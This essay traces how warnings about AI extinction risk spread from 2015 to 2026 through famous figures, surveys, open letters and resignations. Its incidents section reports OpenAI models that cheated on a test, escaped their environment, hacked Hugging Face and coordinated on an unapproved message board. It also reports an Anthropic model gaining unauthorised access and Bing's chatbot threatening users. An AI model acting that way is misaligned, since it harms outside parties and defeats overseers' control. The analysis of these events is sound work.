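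Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars: both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on them productively yet. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng repeated the comparison on 9 March 2016, the day AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol.

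Ng's comparison concedes that advanced AI could be dangerous, but dismisses the danger as too distant to work on. This is unconvincing to anyone who expects such systems within a few decades.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows had a single question, which asked when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Most put it more than 25 years away. Etzioni presented the answers as evidence that experts didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat, but he hadn't asked them whether it was one.

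Stuart Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, although he was one of the field's most prominent worriers. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked highly cited researchers about the danger directly. More than half of those who replied had given at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he didn't withdraw the conclusion he had drawn from the poll.

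### The White House report of 2016

The US government first responded to the wave of warnings in October 2016, in the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report mentioned that "influential industry leaders" had recently highlighted the fear of losing control of AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints the relevant passages. President Obama told Wired that "all of us" had spoken to people like Musk, so the warnings had reached the top of the government.

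But the report deferred to private-sector experts on how soon general AI might arrive, and they thought it was at least decades away. It gave long-term concerns little weight, partly on the grounds that the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. It did recommend some research on longer-term capabilities, which MIRI welcomed.

Professional bodies had pushed for a sceptical conclusion. In its submission, AAAI said that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it, and complained about commentary by prominent people from other disciplines. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group complained about media attention to the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". AAAI still supported safety research, and asked for money to create a discipline of AI safety engineering.

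Officials discussed the subject because of the famous men but deferred to the experts on what to conclude. This is roughly what one would expect if testimony counts for more when the speaker knows the field, but a wish to avoid an expensive or unpopular policy would have led officials to the same conclusion.

### What the money did

The clearest effect of the first wave was financial. Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and academics applied for grants instead of mocking him, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Bostrom's institute in Oxford received $1.5 million. The money made the subject respectable to work on, though the researchers who applied hadn't necessarily changed their minds about extinction.

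In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they feared leaving advanced AI to Google. Altman had written that February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The largest effect of the executives' alarm may have been to help create the company that later released ChatGPT and set off a race to build more powerful systems.

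### Stuart Russell

Some people in the field were already worried about AI in 2015, so the fear was never quite limited to outsiders. Stuart Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook, whose first edition, in 1995, raised the question of what would happen if AI research succeeded. By 2015 he was telling colleagues that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

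Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from May 2015, lists others who had spoken out, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, who had said that human-level AIs "will not be under our control". The post recalls that in about 2007 people dismissed the subject as one for internet crackpots. After Hawking, Musk and Gates had spoken, people said instead that no real expert was worried. If this memory is right, the three men forced critics to find a better objection but didn't win the argument.

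Russell also said that senior researchers who had never expressed concern in public privately thought the field must take the issue very seriously. Pluralistic ignorance would produce this pattern. He didn't name them, though, and people who raise a worry with Russell are probably more worried than the average researcher. The publicity may also have discouraged some from speaking up. The New Yorker's 2015 article describes a debate so polarised that researchers found it hard to take a middle position.

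### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton changed his mind mainly about how good digital intelligence could become, and how soon. He had spent decades developing neural networks, systems loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. In early May 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google and told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023).

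He gave his fullest reasons in The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023). For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he said, he had believed that the brain was better than the computer models that imitated it. Then he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny. He began to think that digital intelligence might be a better kind, because thousands of copies of a model can share what each one learns, while people have to teach each other slowly. He now expected AI to surpass people in perhaps five to twenty years, and saw a "significant chance" that it would wipe out humanity. When the interviewer pressed him for a number, he said that someone who understands very little about two possibilities should say 50%.

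Hinton also said that he had "always kind of ignored" the existential threat. His remarks at a Royal Society meeting in 2015 only partly support this. He already argued then that people might lose control of AI, but he thought AI that capable wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. A reporter for The New Yorker heard him say that it would arrive "no sooner than 2070". Asked whether people could control it, he answered that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that a baby controls its mother only because of how biology has wired her, an example he used again in 2023. He told Bostrom that he carried on with the research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

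Accounts of what changed Geoffrey Hinton's mind differ a little. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023) reports that he grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT, while Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes the turning point as AI understanding a joke. Google had published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. If the joke was decisive, Hinton took about a year to work out what it implied or to say so in public. It is more likely that several things changed his mind and that the joke is singled out because it makes the best story.

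Part of the change in May 2023 was that Geoffrey Hinton became freer to speak. He gave his age as one reason for leaving Google and said another was that anyone who works for a company censors themselves to some degree. But he had already said in March, while still employed there, that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, so leaving can't explain the whole change.

### Yoshua Bengio

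Bengio's account is more detailed and easier to check. He wrote it in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument that a superhuman AI might pursue the wrong goals. Reading it made him more aware of the risk but didn't change his belief that AI research was on a good course, because he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away".

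When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two he grew more and more impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had thought language models lacked, apparently without any fundamental change in design. For more than two years he had been working on a method that might close the rest of the gap. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

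Bengio's January 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, fits this account of his earlier views. The magazine introduced it by saying that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood the state of computer science, but Bengio agreed that researchers should discuss the eventual consequences. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. He had always thought the danger was possible, and in 2023 he came to think it was close.

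Bengio's account of his emotional reaction is harder to check. TIME reported that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, but in his own essay he says he began by looking for its mistakes and grew concerned gradually over the winter and spring. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported in May 2023 that Bengio didn't quite agree with Hinton, which fits the gradual account better. Bengio warns that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking. He also says he had looked away from the risks because it was painful to think that his life's work might do great harm.

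That last point makes his testimony more persuasive, since a warning is easier to believe when it hurts the person giving it. But Hinton and Bengio shouldn't count as fully independent witnesses. They reacted to many of the same systems, and Bengio credits a talk by Hinton with explaining why human-level AI would quickly surpass humans.

### Yann LeCun and other dissenters

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but the same chatbots did not alarm him. The three men's views had been much closer in 2015. According to *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun said then that human-level AI wasn't near, but agreed with Musk that important issues would arise when it was. He thought people should discuss the risk but not act on it yet.

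| | 2015–16 | 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI no sooner than 2070, and hard to control | Smarter than people in perhaps 5 to 20 years, with a significant chance of extinction |
| Bengio | Far off, but worth discussing | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, and nobody knows how to control it |
| LeCun | Not near, but important issues once it is | Chance of catastrophe effectively zero |
| Russell | Superintelligence in more than 25 years, but work on control should start now | Still worried |

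LeCun's figure is from 2025, when Field described his estimate as effectively zero. He has two main reasons. He argues that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and can't plan well enough to reach human-level intelligence. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. He also argues that the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence itself, so engineers can build capable machines without that urge.

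The first reason explains why ChatGPT didn't shorten his timeline as much as it shortened Hinton's and Bengio's. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against low estimates of what language models can do, but they have little bearing on his second reason. Nathan Lambert accepted the proofs without coming to fear extinction.

What LeCun, Hinton and Bengio already believed about control may explain their disagreement better than corporate interests do. LeCun worked for Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 to 2025, but Hinton worked for Google for nearly all of those years and reached the opposite conclusion. Hinton doubted in 2015 that people could control something smarter than themselves, and Bengio had accepted Russell's reasoning in principle. When their timelines shortened, they had cause for alarm, while LeCun would have had much less even if his timeline had shortened too. Three people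 are too few to establish this, though reactions to AI's results in mathematics followed the same pattern.

### What anyone has measured

AI researchers who responded to Grace and colleagues' survey in October 2023 were no more worried than respondents the year before. This suggests that the warnings of 2023 did not persuade other researchers, though they might have been less worried if Hinton and Bengio had kept quiet. Researchers may also have become more willing to speak out, which the survey didn't measure.

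The closest thing to an experiment on the public is a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks. She showed news items about AI and extinction to 500 American and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The items listed in *Paper Summary* include a video of Musk and a CNN report about Hawking's warning.

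The CNN report seemed especially effective, and one reader of the study suggested this was because of Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the video is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that an article mainly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. The items also differed in length, format and content, there was no control group, and participants gave their second answer straight after the first, so we can't tell from the study how much a famous name adds. A proper test would give everyone the same warning and randomly vary whether it came from Hinton, Musk or an unknown engineer. No one seems to have published such an experiment on extinction risk.

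*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also finds little strong evidence that, outside the laboratory, warnings by authority figures increased public interest in AI's existential risk, despite prominent coverage. In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Kahn (2026) writes that warnings by Musk, Altman and Hinton occasionally made headlines but never stayed in the public's mind, whereas the resignation of the much less famous Jacob Coxon did. This is a journalist's impression, not a count of articles or searches. If Kahn is right, fame was neither necessary nor sufficient to hold the public's attention, and the public's readiness to listen mattered more.

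The only evidence that these scientists changed officials' minds is anecdotes and appointments. Bengio and Russell both testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and that November governments chose Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. These invitations gave worried insiders more official access than they had in 2016. But officials who were already concerned would naturally invite experts who shared their concern, and nobody appears to have counted how often legislators cited Hinton or Bengio, or checked whether those who did were already worried.

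## Open letters and joint statements

The best-known open letter about AI risk, from March 2023, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major company stopped. Open letters seem to have done more to make AI risk respectable to discuss than to change what companies do, although most of the testimony for this comes from the letters' organisers. Signatures are an unreliable measure of opinion, because many people sign letters they only partly agree with.

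| Date | Letter | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Over 70 at first, later 11,251 |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Follow 23 general principles | Several thousand |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 1,100 at first, later 31,810 |
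| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Over 350 at first |
| June 2024 | "Right to warn" letter | Let AI company staff criticise their employers | 13 |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people at first |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit its development until two conditions hold | Over 700 at first, later 134,015 |
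| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Keep humans in charge of AI | Dozens of organisations |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | US support for tools that could slow AI development | 1,134 at first, later 1,171 |

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a private conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and academics from other fields. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it, and the participants drew up a list of research priorities, according to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge. FLI then published a letter recommending that research. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 people had signed by 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind.

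The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. Its strongest line is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it never mentions extinction or loss of control. Its signatories included Eliezer Yudkowsky, but also Yann LeCun, who later put the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero, and Oren Etzioni, who argued the following year that experts didn't consider superintelligence a threat. The signatures show that many prominent researchers thought safety research respectable, but not that they were worried.

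On 15 January Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants to carry out the letter's recommendations, as Stop Killer Robots reported. That July, FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications. Musk probably would have given something without the letter, since he was already worried about AI and had attended the conference. The conference may have mattered more than the letter, because it brought a donor together with researchers who had a list of projects to fund.

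FLI held its second conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Participants voted on draft principles for AI, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Two of these are that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that planning for catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

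Requiring 90% agreement favours principles that most people can follow without changing their plans, and the Asilomar principles had no deadline or means of enforcement. FLI's 2023 letter quotes the Asilomar principle that people should manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" and says this isn't happening.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. The labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material, and legal liability for harm.

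Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The early count was unreliable because someone shared the letter before FLI was ready and pranksters added false names. FLI now lists 31,810 signatures, while *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports over 50,000 within two months. The higher figure may include names that FLI hadn't checked.

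Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several other non-profits. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could have granted it but did not sign, so nearly all the signatories were asking someone else to stop. Musk was an exception, because he had just incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

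The Future of Life Institute's precedent was a pause in genetic engineering research. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and biologists waited until they agreed on rules at a conference at Asilomar the next year. Several of the eleven were giving up experiments of their own, and most of the field depended on public grants. The AI companies of 2023, by contrast, were competing for customers and investors, and no funding agency could make them stop.

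Gizmodo (2023) concluded six months later that the letter had been more like a starting gun than a pause. That September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. But even a pause would have been hard to credit to the letter. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so it could perhaps have announced a pause without changing its plans much.

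In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), FLI president Max Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main goal was to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, because many were anxious but feared looking like Luddites. Axios also wrote in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

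Tegmark gave this account after the pause had failed to happen. In the week the letter came out, FLI had written that its "central hope" was for the companies to pause and coordinate. The two statements are compatible, since a person can hope for something without expecting it, but the later one makes the letter look more successful. Tegmark's account has some independent support. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signatories that spring, before anyone could know how the six months would end, and found that almost none had signed with much hope of a pause.

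Geoffrey Hinton's case shows that some people needed more than a letter to feel free to speak. His remark that March about AI wiping out humanity came a few days before the pause letter became public, so the letter can't have prompted it. He didn't sign the letter because he didn't want to criticise Google or its competitors publicly while he still worked at Google. He signed the extinction statement in May, after leaving. Anyone tracking his beliefs by his signatures would mistake his departure from Google for a change of mind between March and May.

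Press coverage of the letter was intense, and reporters still treated it as a landmark years later. But ChatGPT was four months old and OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the letter came out, so newspapers would have written a great deal about AI that spring anyway. The letter probably did less to increase the coverage than to turn it towards slowing down AI development, which few politicians or journalists had been discussing.

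**Officials.** *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), by FLI's executive director, lists what governments did in the year after the letter, including a US executive order, the Bletchley summit and the European Union's AI Act. Aguirre doesn't quite say that the letter caused them, and it can't have caused the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, cited the letter within days when it urged governments to adopt its ethical rules for AI. But it had published those rules in 2021, so the letter gave it an occasion to repeat an existing request.

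### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know whether the expert signatories agreed with what they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. From 143 emails they got 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

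Nobody Struckman and Kupiec heard from wanted AI development to continue at its current speed, but the respondents agreed on little else. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears, and many talked instead about misinformation, lost jobs, phishing or the power of a few companies.

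Some signatories wanted to prompt regulators to act, and others wanted the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few whose main concern was extinction. He thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build powerful AI, and he liked the letter because it brought together people with different worries.

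The study was a course project, and only about a quarter of the people contacted replied. It gives no number for the "large majority", and its questionnaire had no question about the probability of extinction. A signatory who doesn't "envision" an apocalypse might still give it a 5% chance, as the median AI researcher did that year. Still, a few dozen interviews are enough to show that people sign for very different reasons, and that it would be a mistake to assume all 30,000 signatories feared extinction.

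Not signing the letter is also weak evidence of a person's views. About a third of the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey preferred slower progress, so far more researchers probably held that view than signed. Some of those who didn't sign may have objected to the length of the six-month pause, the organisers or a few sentences, and others may never have seen the letter.

### One sentence in May 2023

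The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, avoided most of these objections by asking signatories to agree to very little. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which ranks the danger that AI will wipe out humanity with pandemics and nuclear war and says that reducing it should be "a global priority". It doesn't give a probability, a date or a policy, so people who put the chance of extinction at 2% and at 90% can both sign it, as can people who disagree completely about regulation.

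This let the centre combine two kinds of signatory. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though they had not signed the pause letter two months earlier. Company heads know their own systems and attract press coverage, but people suspect their motives. Hinton and Bengio, who by then had no AI company to promote, made it harder to dismiss the statement as marketing. Getting such a broad list meant asking for no promises, so nobody could later check whether the signatories had kept to what they signed.

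The centre had the more modest aim of making severe risks easier to talk about and creating common knowledge that many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers are privately worried, but each will speak only if at least three others do. Nobody goes first, so all ten stay silent. If an organiser collects four names in private and publishes them together, each of the four has the three others they needed, and the other six can safely join in. All ten then speak without any of them having changed their mind.

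The statement probably had little effect on beliefs. The three company heads had little new to reveal, since Altman, for one, had already written about the danger in 2015. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk also didn't rise in the year the statement was published.

The statement's effect on what officials said is easier to see. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. But Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had already discussed existential threats with the same three company heads on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. Their direct access to him may have mattered more than their signatures.

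### Distraction and hype

Some of the scholars cited in the pause letter criticised it. Its first footnote, which supports the claim that AI poses "profound risks", begins with a 2021 paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March 2023 the four replied that the letter was about imaginary "digital minds" and ignored harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted rules that would force companies to be open about their systems and answer for the results. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also called the letter's dangers science fiction and thought it distracted from real ones.

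A related complaint was that the letter advertised the products it warned about, because an investor who believes a chatbot is nearly powerful enough to end civilisation may reasonably conclude that it can also make money.

FLI answered both points within days. It wrote that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive" and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against present harms. On hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about how soon general AI would arrive, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right.

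Struckman and Kupiec's interviews support both sides. Most of the signatories they reached worried about the same things as Gebru and Bender, so the letter hadn't distracted them from those concerns. But the critics were right that the headlines were about something else, and people who mainly feared misinformation had signed a text about losing control of civilisation. The two camps also supported several of the same policies, including audits and legal liability. Later experiments on the public tested whether one fear crowds out the other and found little sign that it does.

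Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's organisers were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a company to protect, but his point about tactics doesn't depend on that. A letter that accuses companies of a reckless race may win public support but put off the few people who could do what it asks.

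### Employees, red lines and a prohibition

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. A year after the extinction statement, junior staff evidently didn't feel as free to speak as their chief executives did. Two weeks before the letter, under pressure from the press, OpenAI had already promised to stop enforcing agreements that kept former employees from criticising it, so the letter didn't cause that promise.

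The letters of autumn 2025 were addressed more to governments than to companies. On 22 September the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. Its signatories, more than 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits to what AI may do. The organisers left the choice of limits to diplomats, offering only examples such as a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. Governments don't appear to have reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

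A month later FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch on 22 October, including Prince Harry. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The number of signatures has since passed 134,000.

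The 2025 petition to ban AI "superintelligence" shows that a letter can make a specific demand and still attract many signatures. But the added names came mostly from the public. As with the pause letter, the heads of the leading AI companies, who would have to stop development, did not sign. No government is known to have imposed such a ban in the following six months. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) pointed out on the day of the petition's release that Silicon Valley hadn't heeded FLI's earlier letter.

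The statement showed that the issue no longer belonged to one political side. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) extended this broad support from individuals to organisations. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Unions and churches can mobilise their members, which a list of professors can't do. But many of them joined to protect jobs, children or human dignity, so their support is little evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

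### The companies' own letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" such development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI staff could now sign a warning alongside their bosses, whereas in 2024 they had hidden their names when asking for the right to criticise.

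The request was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, only to make sure that slowing down would be possible. But ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The request was a careful compromise between 1,134 people, some of whom might not have signed a demand for a slowdown.

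Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, which revived the old question about their motives. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain from warning about their own systems. One possible answer is rules that suit them, since a limit on the pace of all frontier AI development could protect whichever company is ahead when it begins. Warning that their systems are dangerous also advertises how powerful those systems are.

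The signatories cite competition as the reason, writing that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. For example, two companies might each value a joint slowdown at 3, a race at 2, racing while the other slows at 4, and slowing while the other races at 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. A company in this position would sincerely ask for a coordinated slowdown while continuing to race. A cynical company that wanted credit for asking would do the same, so observers can't tell the two apart from their signatures or their racing.

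Steps that put a company at a disadvantage before its rivals have to match them would be better evidence. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Much of this might have happened without the letter. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the week before, and Hassabis had recently called for an international standards body, with Altman's support. On the day the letter came out, Altman said in a podcast interview that it might be necessary to pace AI development. Executives had begun making these remarks on their own, and the letter turned them into a joint position.

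Seven weeks later, a bipartisan group of representatives wrote to US House leaders to ask for AI guardrails. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026), they urged Congress to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". The letter came eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and "warning shots" sounds more like a reference to incidents than to a petition.

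## Incidents and the resignation of September 2026

People have long predicted that a "warning shot", a visible but limited AI failure, would change minds about AI risk. The best test of that prediction so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Some researchers and executives cited the attack as a reason to slow AI development. Congress paid much more attention seven weeks later, when a 27-year-old researcher resigned from Anthropic and several of his colleagues publicly agreed with him.

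### What a warning shot should do

Much of the optimism about AI risk depends on the expectation that people will react to early signs of harm. This was one reason many sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration thought extinction unlikely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a fire alarm mainly lets people leave a building without looking foolish, and that nothing would do this for advanced AI. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. Among students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. If Yudkowsky is right about how alarms work, an incident should change little until respected people react to it openly.

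### Tay and Bing

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay became a standard example in discussions of AI ethics, but it had no visible effect on views about losing control of AI, and the White House report of that October gave such concerns little weight. This was reasonable because people had deliberately taught Tay to misbehave and Microsoft could turn it off.

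Bing's chatbot was a stranger case because nobody had set out to make it behave badly. In February 2023 it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, then began relaxing the limit within days. The incident may have made some people more willing to sign the pause letter, which came out about six weeks later, but OpenAI had also released GPT-4 in between. AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 were, on average, less worried than those surveyed the year before.

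### The resignations of 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company. They had led the team responsible for making superintelligent systems safe. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the "right to warn" letter.

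The lasting results of the resignations mostly concerned the right to complain about AI companies. OpenAI stopped enforcing its non-criticism agreements, and California later gave some legal protection to whistleblowers at AI companies. But OpenAI disbanded Leike's team, Leike went to work for Anthropic, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 four months after the resignations. Nobody seems to have measured whether the resignations changed anyone's estimate of AI risk.

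### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, said it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software, and that the models tried to cheat. They escaped from an environment that OpenAI had called "highly isolated", reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its systems to get it. The attack took place over a weekend and did limited damage.

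Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, objected to headlines about a "rogue" AI, saying that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). His description is fair, but it doesn't count against the usual argument for AI risk, which doesn't require an AI to rebel. The argument is that a system pursuing an ordinary goal, such as a high test score, may do harmful things nobody asked for because they help it reach that goal. The incident is much weaker evidence that people couldn't stop such a system, since OpenAI eventually intervened.

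METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that the agents had used an unapproved shared message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, describes how the board came back after it was wiped.

People inside the companies may have learned less from the attack than outsiders did. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the attack looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. Anthropic had disclosed in April that one of its models had gained unauthorised access during internal use. A researcher found out when the model emailed him while he was having lunch in a park.

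Outsiders can react only to the warning shots they hear about, and OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack. Laws in California and New York require companies to report only safety incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that an earlier version would have covered the attack, and that OpenAI and others had lobbied to weaken it.

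### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, posted a seven-message thread on X. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives toned this down for the press but admitted their fear in private.

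Coxon was a fairly junior witness. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, or six weeks according to some critics, and had worked on capabilities rather than safety. But he gave up his equity to leave, which makes it hard to see his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value.

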